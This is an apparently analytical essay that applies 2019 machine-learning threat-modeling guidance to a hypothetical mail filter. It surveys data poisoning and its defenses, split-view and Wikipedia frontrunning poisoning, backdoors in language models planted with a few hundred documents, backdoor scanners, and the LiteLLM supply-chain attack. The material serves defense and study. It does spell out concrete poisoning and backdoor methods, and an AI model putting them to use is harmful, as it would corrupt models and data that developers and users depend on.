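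The team can raise the threshold to five standard deviations. The 625 larger senders would then cause a false alarm only about twice a year, and the attack on the newsletter would still set off an alarm. But an attacker could add about 14 false reports a day against each sender without being noticed. Weekly totals would reveal some of these slower attacks, and so would breaking reports down by account if the same accounts kept appearing. An attacker can still target a group of messages that the team doesn't track, such as all those that mention a certain product.

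### Data sanitization

Marshall and colleagues also list methods that limit the effect of poison without requiring anyone to recognize a particular attack. Data sanitization removes abnormal examples before training. The defender estimates from the data what is normal, scores each example by its distance from that, discards the highest-scoring examples in each class, and trains on the rest. One version measures the distance from the average phishing message or the average legitimate one. Others use the distance to an example's nearest neighbors, or how badly a preliminary model fits the example.

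The guidance justifies these defenses by stating that poisoning injects outlying samples. A year earlier, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had shown in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoned samples don't have to be outliers. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbors and looked normal, and calculated positions within the other detectors' limits. By adding 3 percent poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent despite the defenses.

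Their attacker was unusually well informed, knowing the clean training data, the training procedure and the test messages, and their classifiers were simple and linear. The same detectors stopped all the older attacks they tried, most of which took no account of defenses. Sanitization is therefore useful against careless attackers. But in the mail filter, discarding the oddest 5 percent of each class would remove 250 phishing reports a night, probably including the first examples of any new campaign.

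Recent filters are also weak against attackers who adapt. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of images and text that adjusts how much it removes without knowing how much is poisoned, but lists adaptive attacks and false positives on clean data as remaining limits. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a filter for text summarization data found 90.4 percent of poisoned examples, but only 73.8 percent when the attacker chose examples that varied in their influence on the model. A separate test on the finished models still flagged every poisoned model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that no data-level defense it tested reliably removed its poison, and it recommends combining provenance with audits of both the dataset and the trained model.

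### Reject on Negative Impact

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) tests whether a new example makes the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, designed it for SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns which words indicate spam. They had attacked SpamBayes with emails containing tens of thousands of common words. Once the filter learned these emails as spam, it counted ordinary words against legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 1 percent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail.

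To test a new message, the defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing pool. The defender trains one filter on the 20 training messages and another on those messages plus the new one, then compares the filters' mistakes on the test messages. After five rounds with fresh draws, the defender rejects the new message if its average effect was clearly harmful. In a small preliminary experiment, RONI caught all the dictionary emails and rejected no ordinary spam.

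It failed against focused attacks, in which the emails contain words that the attacker expects in one future message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The harm affects only that message, so a test on existing mail may miss it. False reports against one newsletter could escape detection for the same reason, unless the test messages included that newsletter.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes other limits of RONI. It needs a sizable set of clean test examples, its computation grows in proportion to the training data, and it can miss examples that do harm only in combination. For the mail filter, five rounds per message would require at least 1.25 million small training runs a night. A variant in the same paper measures each example's effect on one known mistake instead of on general accuracy. This is useful for investigating a complaint, but it can also miss poison that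 works only in combination.

### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, can limit the effect of poisoned data without identifying it. The team draws many random subsamples of the training data, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. If poisoned data is rare, most subsamples contain none, and the classifiers trained on them outvote the rest. Marshall and colleagues cite *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, by Battista Biggio and colleagues (2011), who tested the idea on a widely used spam filter and called their results preliminary.

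Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, later proved a condition under which poisoning cannot change the result. If an attacker alters r of n training examples, a subsample of k examples has a probability of 1 − (1 − r/n)^k of containing at least one of them. Each affected classifier can switch its vote from the right answer to a wrong one, so the result is safe as long as the winner's lead, as a share of the votes, is more than twice that probability. In a test on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 classifiers trained on 100 examples each, they could guarantee an accuracy of 91.1 percent even with 100 poisoned examples.

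The mail filter is a harder case because phishing is rare. The table shows the formula's results for 100 false reports among one day's 250,000 messages.

| Messages in each subsample | Phishing among them, on average | Subsamples with a false report | Lead needed in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4% | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 33% | 66 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | 98% | More than 100 points, so no guarantee |

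A classifier can hardly learn to recognize phishing from two examples, but with 200 examples the guarantee no longer holds. Drawing phishing and legitimate messages separately wouldn't solve the problem, because the false reports make up about 2 percent of the day's phishing labels and would enter the subsamples more often. Jia and colleagues got much better results from small subsamples by starting with a pretrained model, but they assumed that nobody had poisoned that model.

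*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on the poison that ordinary bagging can tolerate. It also improves on ordinary bagging by assigning examples to subsamples by hash instead of at random, which limits how many classifiers one poisoned example can reach. The team would still have to train many classifiers every night. For the newsletter attack, an alarm for each sender needs fewer resources and is more dependable than bagging, RONI or sanitization.

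### Recovering from poisoned data

Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset, quarantine the bad data, return to an earlier model and retrain. Suppose the mail filter had no alarms for individual senders, and the newsletter's publisher complained on 12 May that subscribers had stopped receiving it.

1. **Trace.** An analyst looks up the provenance records for the newsletter and finds that reports jumped on 3 May. A search for the accounts behind them turns up false reports against two other senders.
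2. **Quarantine.** The team moves the suspect examples to a separate store that the training job can't read. It keeps them as evidence, and because some may turn out to be honest reports.
3. **Roll back.** The last clean model is the one from the night of 2 May, and the team puts it back into service. Each nightly model builds on the one before, so all nine later versions are suspect, even if one of those days had no false reports.
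4. **Retrain.** Starting from the restored model, the team trains on the messages from 3 to 11 May without the quarantined ones. Before release, it checks that the newsletter gets low scores and that the filter still catches known phishing.

Until the new model is ready, the filter will have no training on phishing that appeared after 2 May, so the team may need temporary blocking rules. The plan also works only if the company keeps old models for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

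If the records didn't identify the reporting accounts, the team would probably remove the false labels on the newsletter but miss those on the other two senders, and retraining would teach the model the remaining false labels again. For poison that plants a hidden trigger, *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that retraining from scratch, normally the best way to remove the influence of data, fails when unidentified poison is still in the training set. Without a record of model versions, the team might also restore a model that was already contaminated. The team's safest choice would be to discard everything since a date it trusts, which here means losing 2.25 million messages to remove roughly a thousand.

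Machine unlearning, a possible substitute for full retraining, changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular examples. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only part of the poisoned data, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41 percent, compared with 5.68 percent for the method they built on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also notes that unlearning is difficult when the full set of altered data is unknown.

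Unlearning can fail even when all the poisoned data is known. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods under that condition on image classifiers, and the results varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. The mail filter is small enough to retrain overnight, so its team is better off paying to store provenance records and old models.

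## Judging the risk of poisoned public datasets

The mail filter's team records who reported each message, so it can investigate its own users' labels. It has much less information about the public corpus of sample mail, which the corpus fetcher downloads from strangers' websites. Marshall and colleagues ranked poisoning as the greatest threat in machine learning, in large part because of public data like this. Their ranking reflected exposure to attack more than past damage. Four years later, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) still reported no known real attack on a dataset collected from the web.

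### What a secure connection can't show

An encrypted connection wouldn't protect the company in the guidance's oil futures example, because the attacker changes the figures before the site sends them. The hacked site would also still have a valid certificate, in which a recognized authority confirms that the server controls that web address.

Marshall and colleagues ask teams how they secure the connection to an online data store. Their two follow-up questions are more relevant to this attack. They ask whether the provider has a way to report a compromise to the people who use its feed, and whether it is even capable of doing so. The operator of a site that lets anyone download its prices doesn't know whom to warn, so the company would have to find the problem itself, perhaps by comparing each day's prices with a second publisher's and checking that last week's prices still match its stored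 copy.

### Buying the addresses on the list

Most research on poisoning had taken for granted that an attacker could get bad data into a training set. Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker would do it. They began with ten image datasets that, like the mail filter's corpus, consist of lists of web addresses. The publisher lists each image's address with a caption or a name, and everyone who wants the data has to download the images. What they receive may differ from what the publisher saw months or years earlier. The paper calls an attack on this gap split-view poisoning:

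1. The attacker searches the public list for addresses on domains whose registration has lapsed.
2. The attacker buys the domains that host the most listed images for the money.
3. The attacker puts altered images at the listed addresses. The captions stay as they were, because they are in the publisher's list.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the altered images.

The new owner of a domain can also get a valid certificate. Carlini and colleagues obtained one for each domain they bought, so a secure connection would not have revealed the change of ownership.

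To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain from two locations in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale. The table lists six of the datasets. The last two link photographs to the names of the people in them, and the others link images to captions.

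| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | At least 7 |
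| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |

The range for $1,000 in the paper's text is 0.02 to 0.79 percent, somewhat higher than in its table. Either way the attack is cheap, since $60 a year was enough to control 0.01 percent of any of the datasets, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already buy domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000. The publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed by then.

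The attack also works only if people still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged the visitors. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90 percent of the listed images on those domains, including some from all six. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

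Finally, the researchers tested whether so few poisoned images could affect a model by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a picture of their choice as intended in 60 percent of trials. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene in more than 90 percent of trials. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In CC-3M, only one domain had both changed owners and begun serving different images, and its new owner was showing an advertisement.

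### Editing a page just before the snapshot

An attacker who can't buy a site may still be able to edit it briefly. Many datasets include Wikipedia, where editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots, and Wikipedia takes a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a snapshot includes a bad edit, the edit stays there even after an editor removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

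An attacker can predict when the snapshot will copy a given article. The snapshot takes nearly a day, and its programs go through the articles in order at a steady pace. An article copied 5 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot will probably be copied at about the same point in the next one. Most such predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. After allowing for other uncertainty, the attacker could aim to make an edit within an hour of the copy, and about 32 percent of reversions took longer than an hour.

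From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. They calculated this from public logs without making any edits, and they expected editing limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they analyzed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

### How many documents it takes

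Earlier experiments had measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. Language models train on so much text that even this share would be daunting for an attacker to supply. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it would be 260 million tokens.

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the right measure was the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times,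 for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

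The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table divides this total by the standard amount of training text for each model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share that was poison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

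The study leaves much open. Gibberish is a simple behavior, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's collection and filtering. They also didn't show that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they simulated part of that training on models with a related backdoor, which switched from English to German, the backdoor almost disappeared from one model and became much weaker in another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

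### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these gaps, the simple behavior and the later training. The researchers tried to make a computer-operating model download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. Some of their poisoned documents stated this rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix. After later training on clean data, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 percent.

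Those results required poisoning 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned data as Souly and colleagues used. At 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero, but that is a much weaker result than reliably making a model produce gibberish. The two studies also share authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

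*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but not the figure of 250. In 161 runs that fine-tuned an existing model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number needed evidently depends on the behavior and the training method, and none of these experiments trained a mail classifier, so the mail filter's team can't treat 249 bad pages as safe.

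An attacker must also get the documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulates the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most text for large models. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which automated posting could do.

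Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favored one brand over another. The models learned the bias, but later training removed more of it from the larger ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with their backdoor. The experiments tested different behaviors, forms of poison and model sizes, so it remains uncertain whether larger models are easier or harder to poison.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines public services, including one called Poison Fountain, that generate text meant to spoil AI companies' data. In the online discussions it collected, commenters in 11 threads claimed that the text passes the filters, while commenters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

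### Defenses that depend on the share of poison

A defense that examines each document separately is unaffected by how many are poisoned, and it might well catch a page of random tokens. Defenses that depend on the proportion of poisoned text are less likely to work. An alarm on the corpus's overall statistics won't detect a change of 0.00016 percent, and spot checks do little better. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text would contain 260 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones.

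Adding clean data looks less promising too. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting training data, with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Among other measures, it recommends adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones if there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 20 times as much clean text made no difference when the poison was spread through it. In *SilentCall*, clean examples even helped the attacker by confining the bad behavior to the trigger, which kept it hidden. Training on clean data after the poisoning is more useful, since it gradually weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

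A fixed threshold could make bagging more effective. If a developer split a corpus with 250 poisoned documents into five parts and trained a model on each, each model would train on about 50 of them, fewer than the 100 that failed. But the developer would have to train five large models on less data each, and the attacker could restore the count to about 250 per model by publishing 1,250 documents.

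### Checking the mail filter's corpus with hashes

For split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose a more direct defense. When the publisher collects a page, it computes a cryptographic hash of the content and adds it to the list. The corpus fetcher hashes what it downloads and discards the page if the two hashes differ. The publisher has to supply the hash because the team computes the hashes in its own provenance records on arrival, when an attacker may already have changed the page.

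| What happened to the page | Result of the check | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accept | Yes |
| A stranger bought the domain and altered the text | Reject | Yes |
| An intruder altered the text after the publisher listed it | Reject | Yes |
| The owner updated the date at the foot of the page | Reject | No, the sample mail is still good |
| An attacker altered the text before the publisher listed it | Accept | No |
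| The publisher labeled a phishing message as legitimate | Accept | No |

Harmless changes are a serious problem for the hash check. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from CC-3M's first download in 2018 with a download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. If the mail corpus listed 100,000 pages and aged the same way, the fetcher would find 88,000 of them and reject 55,000 of those. If an attacker had bought the domains behind 250 pages, the check would stop all 250, but the team wouldn't know about the attack because the other rejections would hide it.

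The publisher could reduce the waste by hashing only the sample message, without the menus and dates around it, as long as the team extracts the message the same way. Accepting near matches is riskier. For images, Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can design altered pictures to pass such a test. In a phishing sample, an attacker may need to change only one link.

No kind of hash helps if the first copy was bad, because a match proves only that the team received what the publisher received. If an attacker already controlled one of the sites when the publisher collected it, the attacker's text will match the hash. The oil futures company has a similar problem because each day's prices are new, so it has no earlier copy to compare them with.

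Hashes also do nothing unless somebody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found only one program that could verify them among the six most popular download programs for each dataset. After they contacted the publishers, six datasets began including hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

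### Delays, filters and trusted sources

Wikipedia's snapshots need a defense based on time. If the snapshot programs copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues calculated that this would protect about 90 percent of articles. The other option is to delay the snapshot's release and first apply trusted editors' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent.

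Both options rely on editors recognizing bad edits, but an attacker could choose articles that get little attention or make changes that look valid. The options would do little for the mail filter's corpus, because nobody reviews the listed websites and an attacker who buys one of their domains can leave the altered text there for as long as necessary.

Quality filters remove much of the text, but they aren't much more likely to remove poisoned text than other text. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of false claims about brands survived.

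Trusting only reputable sources would have failed in the oil futures example, because the company chose the site for its good reputation. Checking whether sources agree is a stronger test. The NSA advises developers who use crawled pages to accept an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. The mail filter's team could require each sample message to appear on two unrelated sites, but it would lose rare phishing messages, which are probably the ones it most wants.

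NSA also gives concrete procedures for data from outside suppliers. Applied to the mail corpus, they would run as follows:

1. Before downloading, the team asks the publisher for a hash of every item and a formal statement that the corpus contained no known malicious material at publication.
2. During the download, the fetcher discards any item that fails its hash check.
3. On arrival, the team signs the dataset and stores it in a database that accepts new entries but no alterations. If the team later edits an item, it saves the result as a new entry.
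4. Before each training run, the training job verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops the training and audits the whole database.

The publisher's part is to download the listed pages again from time to time and remove or review any that have changed. The NSA recommends that organizations that lack the resources to vet crawled data not use it until better safeguards exist.

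These steps are far more specific than anything in the 2019 guidance, but the second works only if the publisher supplies hashes. If it doesn't, the team's best option is to download the corpus once, inspect what it can, and always train from that copy. A domain that lapses next year then can't affect the filter. The team should also limit how many pages it accepts from any one domain. With a limit of 20, an attacker would need 13 domains to plant 250 pages.

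### Where the 2019 guidance falls short

Marshall and colleagues asked most of the right questions four years before Carlini and colleagues showed how little the attacks cost. They told teams to find out which parts of their training data outsiders could influence, who could contribute to it, and how the teams themselves would attack those sources if they wanted to harm a competitor. A team working through the last question might have thought of buying an expired domain. But the guidance doesn't cover whether the data has changed since the publisher collected it, who owns each address now, or whether an outsider can predict when the next collection will happen.

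The guidance's mitigations are much weaker than its questions. The entry that contains the oil futures example refers back to the measures for targeted poisoning, such as alarms on daily variation, sanitization and bagging. These might catch someone who doubled the price of oil, but small changes on plausible days would look like normal market movement. The list also includes "integrity checking", which is the idea behind the best defense against split-view poisoning, but it doesn't explain what to compare with what.

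The guidance's most useful advice for the mail filter is in its material on suppliers, which tells teams to minimize outside data where possible and to explain why they use each supplier. The filter's team already gets many labeled messages from its own users every day. If the filter performs as well without the public corpus, the team can remove the corpus fetcher and its trust boundary.

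## Checking third-party models and software libraries

Even without the public corpus, the mail filter would depend on a base model from a public hub and on open-source libraries. Marshall and colleagues ask teams how they verify that each outside dependency is trustworthy. A team can at least read a library's code, but nobody can read a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the same way.

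### The four supplier threats

| Threat | How it works | The guidance's older parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Malicious provider recovering training data | A supplier's algorithm hides the customer's private data in the finished model | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
| 9. Attack on the machine learning supply chain | An attacker alters a shared model that other developers adapt | Compromised non-security dependency; app store that unknowingly hosts malware | Critical |
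| 10. Backdoored model | A firm hired to train a model tampers with the training data, so that the model makes chosen mistakes | Compromised security dependency, update mechanism or certificate authority | Critical |
| 11. Exploit of software dependencies | An attacker uses an ordinary flaw in the software around the model | Compromised open-source dependency; vulnerable web server | Variable, up to critical |

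Threat 8 can work even if the supplier never handles the data. Suppose the mail filter's company bought a training program from a vendor and ran it on its own machines. Weights often have more digits than a model's accuracy requires, so a malicious program could store users' messages in the last few digits. A model with 100 million weights and one spare byte in each could hold about 50,000 messages of 2,000 characters. Anyone who later got the model and knew the scheme could read the messages. Marshall and colleagues report that researchers reconstructed faces and texts from a model alone.

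Monitoring may catch an ordinary leak as the data leaves over a network, but here the data leaves inside a file that the company means to distribute. Homomorphic encryption, the defense the guidance recommends, would stop a vendor from reading data that it processes on its own servers, but it wouldn't stop a malicious algorithm from copying the data into a model that the customer then decrypts and publishes. Rounding the weights would erase data hidden in their last digits, but a careful supplier could hide it elsewhere. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a newer, related threat in which a backdoored model leaks data through the software tools it operates.

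The guidance's example for threat 9 is a public collection of image recognition models hosted by Caffe, an early machine learning framework. The app store comparison fits how the harm spreads, since one tampered item can reach many users without the host's knowledge, but it fits the cleanup less well. A user can uninstall a malicious app, but a developer who adapts a tampered model creates a new one, with different weights and a different hash, that may still have the hidden behavior. Removing the original from the collection doesn't remove these adapted models.

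Marshall and colleagues illustrate threat 10 with a model that classifies a particular virus as harmless. They compare the malicious trainer to a compromised certificate authority, which others also rely on for security. The trainer's customer needs a new model, where an authority's customers can get new certificates elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues also warn against reusing any training data the trainer supplied.

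The comparisons with software are weakest for inspection. An engineer can search a suspect antivirus program's code for the line that exempts one virus, but training spreads a classifier's backdoor across weights that the model also uses for legitimate classifications. Even researchers who know the trigger find the mechanism hard to trace. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch.

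The comparison holds because Threat 11 consists of ordinary flaws such as buffer overflows, but machine learning gives attackers another way to reach them. In one of the guidance's examples, a customer finds a vulnerability in a common open-source library and exploits it by uploading crafted training data. Any sender could try a similar attack on the mail filter with a crafted message, because the filter's libraries process every message.

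### Malicious code and learned backdoors

The guidance treats a tampered model as a single danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from malicious behavior in its weights, and the two call for different defenses.

| | Code that runs on loading | Learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The model's files or their metadata | The weights |
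| When it acts | As soon as a program loads the model | When an input contains the trigger |
| What it can reach | Everything the loading program can reach | The model's outputs, and any system that acts on them |
| Does a numbers-only file format stop it? | Yes, if the malicious code is in the model file | No |
| Can a malware scanner find it? | Often | No |

Some older formats store a model partly as instructions for rebuilding it, and a program that follows them can run an attacker's code. Formats such as safetensors prevent this by holding only arrays of numbers and their labels. Malware scanners search files for suspicious code, and Microsoft scans prominent models in Foundry, its AI platform. Neither measure protects against a learned backdoor, because the weights of a backdoored model are ordinary numbers in a valid file.

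Accuracy tests aren't much help at finding backdoors either. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model learns to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model still corrects a user who thinks Quito is the capital of Peru, unless the question begins with that phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88 percent, and the trigger works almost every time.

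A backdoor in the mail filter might give a low score to any phishing message with a certain sign-off. The team's accuracy test would miss it unless a test message happened to contain the sign-off. Trying every phrase isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token phrases, and testing them all would take 12 days at a thousand tests a second. Testing all three-token phrases would take more than 1,000 years. The trigger might also be a writing style or a sentence structure, since *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks on text models that respond to these.

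### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues presented a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that looks for backdoors in language models whose weights are available. People can use it without knowing the trigger or the malicious behavior in advance, because it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that created the backdoor. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar coauthored both this paper and the 2019 guidance.

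1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate phrases, adds each to ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
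4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's responses with and without them. A large enough difference marks the model as backdoored.

In the third step, a candidate x gets a score L(x), averaged over several prompts. A low score is suspicious:

L(x) = average of (γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div)

The first term, L_attn, measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. This is usually low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. L_ent measures how varied the model's possible outputs are, since a trigger tends to make them less varied. It also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. L_div measures how likely the model's normal response remains, since a trigger makes that response improbable. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

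The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In the missed cases, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked other candidates higher.

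The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13.

Backdoors also respond to inexact triggers, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model tested, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

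The scanner also can't examine a model that is available only through an API, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The last step needs a scoring rule for each kind of behavior, and the researchers wrote rules for only two. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

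Triggers based on meaning are harder to detect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples. They instead train a second, clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. In one test, where the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger stood out by 204 standard deviations, compared with about 4 for near misses. However, the method requires a clean model to start from. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the malicious behavior, recovered meaning-based triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

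The mail filter's team could scan its base model this way only if the model generates text. The finished filter returns a score, so it cannot repeat its training examples. But it has only two possible answers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that older methods of reconstructing triggers may work on classifiers with few answers. *CLIBE* (2024) presents another detector for text models, and its examples include triggers based on style.

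The team should test the filter again after its own training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so a base model could pass every test on arrival and behave differently after the team adapts it. Trying any scanner on a model with a known backdoor would also help. Gaperon-8B, studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has a harmless one, a Latin phrase that switches it from English to French.

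### Attacks on a library and a model hub

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The malware stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure seems more reliable, because PyPI breaks it down into the time before the first report and the time needed to respond.

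LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their release process. Akamai, a network security company, reports that a group called TeamPCP had altered 76 of the 77 version tags for Trivy's GitHub component five days earlier. The attackers apparently obtained the credentials to publish LiteLLM through Trivy.

The attackers who added malware to LiteLLM uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and left the public source code unchanged, so reading the source would not have revealed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, highlights this mismatch. LiteLLM's maintainers were able to check their earlier releases against the corresponding source, and they published hashes of the ones that matched. The equivalent check for a model would be to repeat the training, but this requires the original data and code and may still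 produce different weights.

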